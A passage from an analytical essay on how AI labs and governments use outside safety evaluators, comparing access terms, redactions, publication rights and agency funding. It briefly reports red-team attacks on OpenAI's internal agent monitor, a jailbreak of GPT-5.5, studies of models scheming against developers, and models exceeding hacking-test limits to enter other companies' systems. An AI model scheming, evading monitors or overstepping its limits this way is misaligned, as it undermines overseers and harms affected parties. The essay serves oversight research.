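| Government capacity | An agency or authorised private bodies could do the testing (Amodei) | Depends on the agency's growth, not the lab's |

### Why some researchers prefer to be outside

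Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before she left in 2022 to found what became METR. She told Time she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI models. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. She described herself as bad at politics and at hiding her disagreements.

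Almost any founder of an evaluation group would praise neutrality, so Barnes's remarks about her own temperament are more revealing. They fit the version of the talent explanation in which an expert would be less useful as an employee than as an outsider. A higher salary would not have made her criticism more welcome at OpenAI. The company could have kept her by becoming more open to disagreement, but hiring more people does not usually make a company more open.

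Barnes's account gives less support to the idea that METR began with skills the labs lacked. Its early work tested whether a model could act on its own, earn money and make copies of itself. She told Time that METR chose this work partly because it required less specialised expertise than testing for biological risks. METR's staff presumably became specialists by doing the work, and a lab's employees could do the same.

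In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same access to its models as an employee. He was studying whether Claude 3 Opus would scheme against its developer in fairly natural conditions. He had already done almost all of the project at Redwood, but the access would let him rerun some experiments in simpler and better ways.

Greenblatt thought other labs should try the arrangement. An outside researcher would have fewer conflicts of interest than an employee, and the lab would have less control over how the research was presented to the public. Labs might also duplicate less work, for example when several share one specialist's test suite.

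He disclosed that Anthropic's communications team had reviewed his message before he posted it, so the company evidently still had influence over the story even though he was an outsider.

Another commenter replied that most of the conflict of interest would remain. A contractor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to criticise the lab, and so does an evaluator who has never had access but would like it one day. Greenblatt agreed that this was a problem for any research that depends on a lab's help, but he thought an outsider with no shares in the company still had substantially less of a conflict than an employee. He had asked Anthropic to pay him as little as possible, though he could not arrange a token wage. The commenter suggested that they might agree and only be using "most" and "substantial" differently.

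The answer depends on how much the researcher values access. Suppose an employee who criticised a lab would lose $1M in pay and shares plus access to the lab's models, while an outsider would lose only the access. Being an outsider would then remove 83% of the penalty for speaking out if the access is worth $0.2M to the researcher, but only 25% if it is worth $3M. Greenblatt could do most of his project without special access, so his answer is convincing for him. The objection is much stronger for a group whose main work is testing unreleased models.

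### Too few auditors or too little access?

Also in 2024, people from Anthropic and METR disagreed about why no outsider was properly auditing the labs. An Anthropic employee wrote that they knew of no third party that could do a strong audit of the company's safety procedures. They called such an audit a "fabricated option", and pointed out that Anthropic had promised to consult outside experts and fund new evaluators. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, had described the lack of widely respected outside judges as the most urgent safety problem the company could not directly address.

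METR had already denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude, for reasons that had a lot to do with the labs. Its tests had been informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. OpenAI had not let it train GPT-4 further or test the final version. METR's denial seemed to support the Anthropic employee, but a critic of Anthropic replied that the company could give METR better access before a release and let it publish its findings.

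A commenter from METR conceded that the group was short of capacity and could not promise every leading lab a thorough evaluation at short notice. But the commenter thought labs' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck, especially for less demanding work such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing a METR employee inside a lab to observe. If a lab gave METR a formal role and METR lacked the staff to run a test, METR would expect to say publicly that the omission was its own fault.

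Anthropic cited a shortage of auditors and METR cited a shortage of access, so each side's main claim suited its own interests. But the METR commenter also admitted a weakness and was willing to take the blame for missing tests, which would have been foolish if staffing were the main obstacle. METR's account therefore deserves somewhat more weight.

The claims support different explanations. If Anthropic's employee was right, a shortage of skilled people was limiting outside auditing, and more money and training should produce more of it, though labs could hire the newly trained experts and the work might still end up in-house. If METR was right, training more auditors would achieve little until labs had a stronger reason to give them access or were legally required to. Access could even become harder as labs grow, because a larger lab has more valuable secrets to protect.

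Later events mostly support METR on the less demanding work. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and METR's *Updates* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI that October with one person each from METR and Redwood. METR had 20 employees when Time profiled it. If each worked 45 weeks a year, one employee's three-week visit would have used a third of 1% of the staff's total time. METR could have spared that in 2024 if a lab had offered suitable access.

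METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, before raising the $71M. But it had received other funding in 2024, so greater capacity may explain part of the change. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and very little time.

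This is all consistent with the Anthropic employee's claim about strong audits. Deciding whether a whole company has kept to its safety policy takes far more than one visitor for three weeks, and Brundage and colleagues rate even the best current audits at their lowest level of assurance. Chris Painter, then METR's policy director, told Time that the tests were not ready and might not be within the next year.

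Limited access can also leave evaluators short of skills, because they learn partly by working inside labs. Clubic reports that Anthropic gives newer partners limited access at first, while it checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports before it received employee-level access. A new group with plenty of money but no such history would still need a lab to give it access before it had proven itself.

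## Cases from the labs: contracts, access terms and incidents

A lab that wants the public to believe its evaluators has to let them publish unfavorable findings, but a private report is enough if the lab only wants their expertise. A lab that wants to save money needs someone else to pay for the work, and one that wants to avoid blame needs courts, regulators or the press to hold the evaluator responsible instead. Private reports would also be consistent with a shortage of skilled people, but a shortage should lead several labs to seek out the same few groups.

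One exercise at OpenAI looks mostly like a search for expertise. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A lab that mainly wanted credibility would have had good reason to let them check the fixes and report the result.

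METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that autumn partly meet that expectation.

### Seven agreements compared

The table compares seven agreements that six evaluators made with the two labs. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

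| Evaluator | Payer | Access | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors; METR takes no fee | Six people with employee-level access, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Ongoing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Review of one risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval | One review, after an earlier pilot |
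| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic, for the first phase | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled in September | Anthropic can approve or reject new evaluators' reports | Five-year investment plan |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Six people; selected models, code, training data and employees | Own conclusions; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Four months |
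| METR at OpenAI | Donors; METR takes no fee | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers | No public results on internal-only models | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
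| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear, probably OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | Unclear |

METR appears twice, as the scarcity explanation predicts. METR's *Featured Research* also lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free.

The payments do not suggest a consistent attempt to save money. Anthropic gets METR's work without a fee but pays Accenture for Faculty's work. It also gave METR a lot of expensive staff time for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The two employees who worked most closely with METR spent substantial time collecting data and giving feedback, and METR believed they knew more about measuring this speedup than anyone else at the company. Anthropic would not have assigned those two if it had wanted to save its own experts the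 work.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and much closer access.

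New evaluators are effectively on probation, so they have the most to gain from pleasing the company at the stage when it can still block their reports. A favourable first-tier report therefore warrants more caution than a favourable one from METR. Readers should also watch whether evaluators who publish harsh findings move up a tier.

In September Altman pledged evaluators "employee-like access", but OpenAI's agreements give them less. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that the November assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive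 tools and models.

Both sides could be right, because access can be deep but narrow. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions are important, but thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A lab mainly concerned with public trust would want someone to check that.

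In its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI gave up the right to redact evidence just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo is allowed to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This suggests OpenAI wanted more than expertise, since a private consultant would not need such a promise. The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI can still withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, and some embarrassing evidence will fall into those categories.

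Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps unverified claims out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI early warning of what its employees have revealed.

### What the choice of Accenture shows

Anthropic chose Accenture's Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, before it announced METR's new access. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic said Accenture's experience of helping businesses and governments use AI would inform the work. The commercial work that creates Accenture's conflict of interest is therefore part of why Anthropic chose it, which fits the specialist explanation better than the independence one.

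The evaluator's size may have mattered too. Anthropic expects labs to use several evaluators at once, and Accenture plans to work for other developers in a similar way. Krell, the security executive who doubted that six people could audit a frontier lab, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. METR would find this difficult, because its six people at Anthropic are about 17% of its staff, and teams of the same size at three labs would take up half. A large consulting firm could hire or reassign people much more easily.

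Anthropic has given the small nonprofit more freedom to publish than it has given Accenture. Under DeAngelo's theory, Accenture would get more freedom because it has many more clients to lose. Anthropic's tiers seem to depend instead on how long it has worked with an evaluator.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, as saying evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". By that standard, Faculty needs the freedom to publish even more than METR does, because Anthropic pays Faculty and Faculty's parent company promotes Anthropic's products. If Anthropic can also stop Faculty from publishing, a favourable report will persuade few people who do not already trust Anthropic.

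Anthropic does not seem to insist that evaluators be small, or fully independent from the start. If it needs many more evaluators, large firms will probably do a growing share of the work. METR could keep the most sensitive reviews, where its reputation matters more than its capacity.

### The dispute over who controls publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI backed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two unnamed people told Reuters that as recently as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators.

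Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It acknowledged that it could approve or reject reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was seeking only redactions of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Those terms are more generous than the ones in its summer agreement with METR and Redwood.

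The labs' concern about secrets is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator could carry ideas to a competitor, even unintentionally. METR disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but evaluators will become more attractive targets if they hold the secrets of several labs.

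The proposed protections would also make outside evaluation less useful. One was to have lab employees watch embedded teams at work, which could discourage staff from speaking openly. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also remove much of the advantage of a shared specialist and worsen the shortage of skilled people.

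Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September: independent control of findings, broad access to labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Some signatories would gain from better access, but the conditions match what the certification model requires, which is that evaluators have enough access to find dangers and enough independence to report them.

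METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a lab can decline to invite an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up in return for privileged access.

### OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified.

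All three saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and said the arrangements would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

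The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw its dealings with evaluators firsthand. Their criticism of the published terms does not depend on why they lost their jobs. Even if OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, other employees may now be more afraid to talk to evaluators.

Suppose 20 employees know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator who can speak to everyone. The evaluator then has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If OpenAI approves only five of them for interviews, that chance falls to 41%. If fear also lowers each employee's chance of speaking to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 10%. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but this would help only if they knew whom to ask for.

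### Did outsiders change anyone's mind?

METR's study of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic is the best available test of whether outside findings are more credible. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and published their report on November 5. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that their best guess, also very uncertain, was that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

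Anthropic had already published similar numbers. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR's main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it did not clearly contradict either.

Even so, thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report persuaded many people that powerful AI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Their reaction surprised him, since the labs had been saying much the same thing. This is one observer's impression, not a survey, but it fits the independence explanation, because a similar claim had more effect when it came from someone other than the lab.

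METR's researchers changed their minds too. They had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because returns to research tend to diminish, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. After seeing the internal evidence, most researchers on the project believed in a doubling. METR's staff could examine the data, but most readers had to trust METR.

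Credibility may not be the whole explanation. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that three of these models finished training between July and October. METR also examined possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, and saw no evidence of significant ones taking effect within a year. Some readers may have responded to this new information, and would have responded the same way if Anthropic had published it.

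In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's progress. An honest in-house analyst could have reached the same conclusion, but outsiders would have had more reason to suspect the analyst of choosing a convenient number.

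METR did contradict Anthropic on one point. It compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, reading the study and Anthropic's safety policy as showing that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood.

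Allowing this criticism had a downside for Anthropic, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence that it was improving its products twice as fast as before. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, so Anthropic may not have planned it with the share sale in mind. Still, the study is a weaker test of a lab's willingness to publish bad news than, for example, a study showing that the company had broken a safety promise.

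### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

Under the agreement for this study, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them. METR admitted that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

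Readers learn very little from the mere fact that a lab has redacted something. Suppose that one report in five contains evidence that the lab would like to hide for its own benefit. The lab redacts parts of 95% of those reports, but also parts of 60% of the others, to protect real secrets. A reader who sees redactions in a report should then raise the chance of self-serving concealment only from 20% to 28%. An evaluator who has seen the hidden text and can publicly object to its removal gives readers much better information.

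METR's newer agreement with Anthropic gives it that right. It also limits redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If Anthropic interprets those categories strictly, it will be much harder for the company to remove most of the key evidence from METR's next report. How strictly it interprets them won't be clear until the first big disagreement.

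A lab can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything, so a reviewer who can challenge only redactions may miss the most important omissions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the full evidence out.

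That review still seems to have influenced Anthropic. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an update on the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, though Anthropic may have planned some of them anyway.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, describes a different arrangement. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and nonpublic information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which nonpublic details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Each company benefits from its private report even if the public sees little, so the arrangement fits the expertise explanation as well as the credibility one.

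### How fast the outsiders worked

Small groups should have an advantage in speed, but slow negotiations could cancel it. OpenAI signed its agreements on November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise. That was longer than Transluce's six-week engagement and more than half as long as Apollo's four months. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access about a month after Amodei's proposal, and their earlier work together probably helped. Neither company spent all of that time negotiating, but the delays still postponed the evaluations.

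Publication can take longer than the work itself. METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system, but their public summary appeared 72 days after they finished. OpenAI may have received the full findings much sooner and so benefited from the groups' speed.

METR's acceleration study took 11 weeks, and the report appeared a week later. METR also published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 the same month Anthropic released the model. An outside group can therefore meet a lab's deadlines if it gets access early enough.

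Reviews of risk reports have been slower. Anthropic published one in August, and METR's reviews of two of its sections appeared on October 20 and November 5, at least 50 and 66 days later. If Anthropic really was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 66 days as it previously would have in about four months. Faster AI research makes even a good outside review go out of date sooner. This gives labs a reason to prefer evaluators who are already inside, and the public a reason to want regular reports on a company instead of a separate review of each model. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to be repeatable for this purpose.

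The Hugging Face investigation shows a different problem with short engagements. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only during the final visit. On the original schedule, they would have had to publish without those transcripts or not publish at all. They had the flexibility to extend their work, but they also needed OpenAI to invite them back.

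They published their findings on August 26, after OpenAI had redacted nonpublic information. They also revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted in Reuters that they had worried a report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

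That admission is good evidence of the access problem described earlier. The investigators may have changed little, and they may have been right that a harsher report would lead to less scrutiny in the long run. But an evaluator that protects its future access this way publishes a somewhat different report from the one it would write if the law guaranteed access.

### Who gets the blame

Outsourced tests can cause incidents, which offer a good way to check whether labs shift blame to outside groups. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified cases in which its models went beyond the intended limits of hacking tests. It attributed these cases to the tests' configurations and controls, combined with the growing abilities of recent models. It also said that such tests sometimes use models with lowered safeguards to measure what the models can do.

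Under this explanation, some of the responsibility may fall on whoever configured the test, but some must fall on the company that built the model and let an outsider use it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI presented the incidents as a reason to collaborate more with evaluators, which would be strange if it had hired them mainly to take the blame.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI despite its use of outsiders, ITPro reports. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and criticised OpenAI's culture for putting growth ahead of safety. But the attack began in OpenAI's own testing, so the lawsuit cannot show how a court would divide responsibility when a contractor ran the test.

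That question arises more directly in the 2026 tests involving the security contractor Irregular, in which models from Meta and Google entered other companies' systems. A lab could shift blame in such a case only if the affected companies and regulators pursued Irregular instead. They would have good reasons to pursue the lab, since it controls the model and has far more money.

Suppose a test causes $50M of damage, a court finds the contractor 60% responsible, and the contractor can pay only $5M. If each company owes only its own share, the lab pays $20M and the victims lose $25M. If the law lets victims recover the full amount from either company, the lab pays $45M. Using a small contractor therefore saves the lab a lot of money under the first rule and very little under the second. A lab that wanted reliable protection would choose a well-insured contractor and write the division of responsibility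 into the contract.

The November agreements do not look like attempts to create this protection. METR, Apollo and Transluce mainly examine models, records and tests inside OpenAI, so OpenAI remains in charge of the systems that could cause damage. The agreements could still protect OpenAI's reputation, since the company can point to respected evaluators after an accident. But much of the press coverage, including the Mother Jones article, criticised OpenAI for keeping control over what the evaluators could see, which suggests that the agreements do not protect its reputation very well.

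### Whether evaluators help labs avoid regulation

Some critics worry more about future laws than about blame for past accidents. If politicians see respected nonprofits working inside the labs, they may conclude that voluntary checks are enough, even though the labs choose the evaluators and set the terms. The Trump administration has encouraged labs to police themselves, and the White House Accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but does not explain how it should work.

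On this view, honest evaluators could delay regulation more than dishonest ones, because politicians have more reason to trust them. Evaluators' need for access makes the problem worse, because one that wants to be invited back might avoid calling for rules the lab opposes, or describe a weak agreement as an encouraging first step.

The best reply is that evaluators also produce the evidence that regulators need. Chris Painter, now METR's president, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack and on patterns of risk across the industry. METR's findings about Anthropic raised concern about AI systems building their own successors, and some people in the field want new rules to prevent this. Thezvi, who welcomed the OpenAI agreements but objected to their limits, also suggested that Congress obtain the full version of METR's Anthropic report, and repeated a proposal to subpoena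 the company. Politicians would have known much less about what to ask for if METR had not revealed that the longer report existed and that Anthropic had removed its most important evidence.

The disagreement is partly about what governments would have done without the evaluators. Voluntary evaluation may have done harm if it made strong laws seem less urgent to governments that would otherwise have passed them, but even limited evaluation improved matters if governments would have done nothing. Its effect could also change over time, with evaluators first providing the evidence for a law and later giving labs an argument against strengthening it.

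Evaluators can reduce the risk by reporting what they could not examine as prominently as what they found. METR did this with Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo has the right to do it at OpenAI. Evaluators can also refuse to let a lab describe a narrow review as a general approval of its safety. A lab could still use an evaluator's name in a political argument, but these steps would give its opponents something specific to quote in reply.

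## Cases from governments: lack of capacity or a choice to delegate

A government that wants to check a frontier model can use its own staff, hire an outside group, or make the lab hire one. The UK mostly tests models with its own staff. The EU hires outside groups and also expects labs to bring in outside evaluators. The US tests models in-house on a much smaller budget than the UK's, and Congress is considering licensing private bodies to check the labs.

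A government might delegate because it cannot hire the people it needs. It would then be expected to delegate less once it has more money and can offer better pay. A government that can hire might still delegate for flexibility, because it needs some skills for only a few months. It would then keep its regular testing in-house, and its outside spending could grow along with its staff. A government might also prefer private oversight, perhaps to limit the state's power over AI. In that case, it might delegate even the tests that its own staff could run well.

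### Britain tests models itself and pays others for research

The UK has gone furthest in building its own capacity. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66M a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5B worth of public computing. It tests leading models before and after release.

The AI Security Institute can also pay its experts unusually well for a government body. According to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the highest level, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The post is outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff. Labs can still pay more, but the UK has loosened a pay restriction that a bigger budget alone would not have changed.

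According to the same advertisement, the cyber team itself builds simulated networks for models to attack and tests frontier models before release. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. UK AISI had already broken the safeguards once, so it probably had the skill to try again. A larger institute could have the same difficulty if it still tested only by agreement.

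UK AISI's outside contracts are small and cover unusual jobs. In October 2025, it gave a contract of about £64,000 to SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, to review the institute's own methods of assessing risk. UK AISI held no competition, citing technical reasons, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. The contract cost slightly less than the lowest annual salary in the job advertisement, so the institute could have hired someone for similar money. But an employee could not have provided independent criticism, which a government tester can need for the same reason as a lab.

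A larger contract looks more like a case of flexibility. UK AISI hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice from UK AISI's parent department, says the institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the report. DSIT valued the contract at £720,000. The institute would have had little reason to hire those writers permanently, since it needed them for a single edition.

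Most of the outside money goes to research. An early programme, the Challenge Fund, had £5M and offered up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. By February 2026 a later programme, the Alignment Project, had raised £27M and was funding 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000 each.

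These figures probably exaggerate the increase in government spending, because the £27M includes money from other partners. UK AISI says its grants total more than £15M. Spending £15M over three years would take about 8% of its current budget each year. But the institute did expand its support for outside research when it already had a large technical team, and its own researchers study alignment too, so lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so the institute has good reason to pay for many at once, including some that its own staff would not have chosen.

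UK AISI pays outsiders to look for better methods, but it runs the pre-release tests and advises ministers itself. Its grants don't give outsiders authority over the labs' models. This division of work is close to what Hart and colleagues' theory of public contracting would recommend, because governments can buy innovation more easily than judgement.

### The American shortage is partly a choice

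CAISI has strong staff but little money. It received $10M for fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15M because it also counts a $10M loan spread over two years. This difference explains why estimates of the gap with the UK vary. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

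Pay is an obstacle to government hiring. The Institute for Progress bases its estimates on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. With benefits and overheads, each employee costs about $350,000, so $10M would support 28 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. CAISI could use special hiring routes to pay senior researchers more. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Congress that testing experts were especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more elsewhere. He suggested bringing them in for temporary "tours of duty".

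CAISI also faces hiring obstacles unrelated to salaries. It requires US citizenship, which excludes many people working in AI, and it may hire only a limited number of "critical technical experts." In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to remove that cap but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency, and CAISSI is CAISI's new name.)

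At least once, CAISI found a highly qualified expert and the administration removed him. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led the centre for four days in April. Transformer reports that the administration removed him partly because it disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026) noted in a letter asking the commerce secretary to explain the changes. The departures are not in dispute, though Khanna is a Democrat and was criticising a Republican administration. AP reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader.

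The US government could afford a much larger centre. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84M a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. If the US spent the same share of its budget on AI testing as the UK does, it would spend $850M. The institute wants CAISI to grow, and it based these estimates partly on conversations with evaluators. But even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be a very small part of federal spending. A lack of capacity can explain why CAISI needs outside help this year, but not why the government hasn't given it more capacity.

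Congress has moved slowly. The House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20M a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who wrote it, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100M, but withdrew the amendment because he could not say exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer gives another reason for the low figure: a procedural rule capped the bill at $20M. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how Congress works, even though members of both parties want CAISI to have more money.

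Despite all this, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Labs frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings. Three years of appropriations and the loan come to $40M, so even if CAISI had spent all of it on evaluations, each would have cost less than $1M.

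It is hard to tell how good those evaluations were. Transformer points out that the published cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found weaknesses and kept them secret for security reasons, but outsiders cannot check because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June.

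CAISI also uses outside groups. It gave SecureBio a major contract for biological evaluations, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered guest positions and partnerships with nonprofits alongside ordinary jobs. The Institute for Progress would keep this mix of staff and outsiders in a larger CAISI. It sets aside 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, so that CAISI can use specialists without building every skill in-house. It assumes another 8% for computing, so its $84M budget would include about $7M for outside work, and its minimal $26M budget about $2M. Under this plan, outside spending would grow in proportion to CAISI's budget.

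Arguments for flexibility often also involve pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the government should prepare to bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It says that keeping hundreds of specialists on permanent staff at private-sector pay would cost too much and probably be impossible under current limits. It adds that most people with up-to-date skills work outside government, and that the skills needed will change as threats do. Raising pay limits would address only part of this argument, because even an agency that could afford any expert would have trouble predicting which ones it would need in an emergency.

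### What the Scale AI agreement saved

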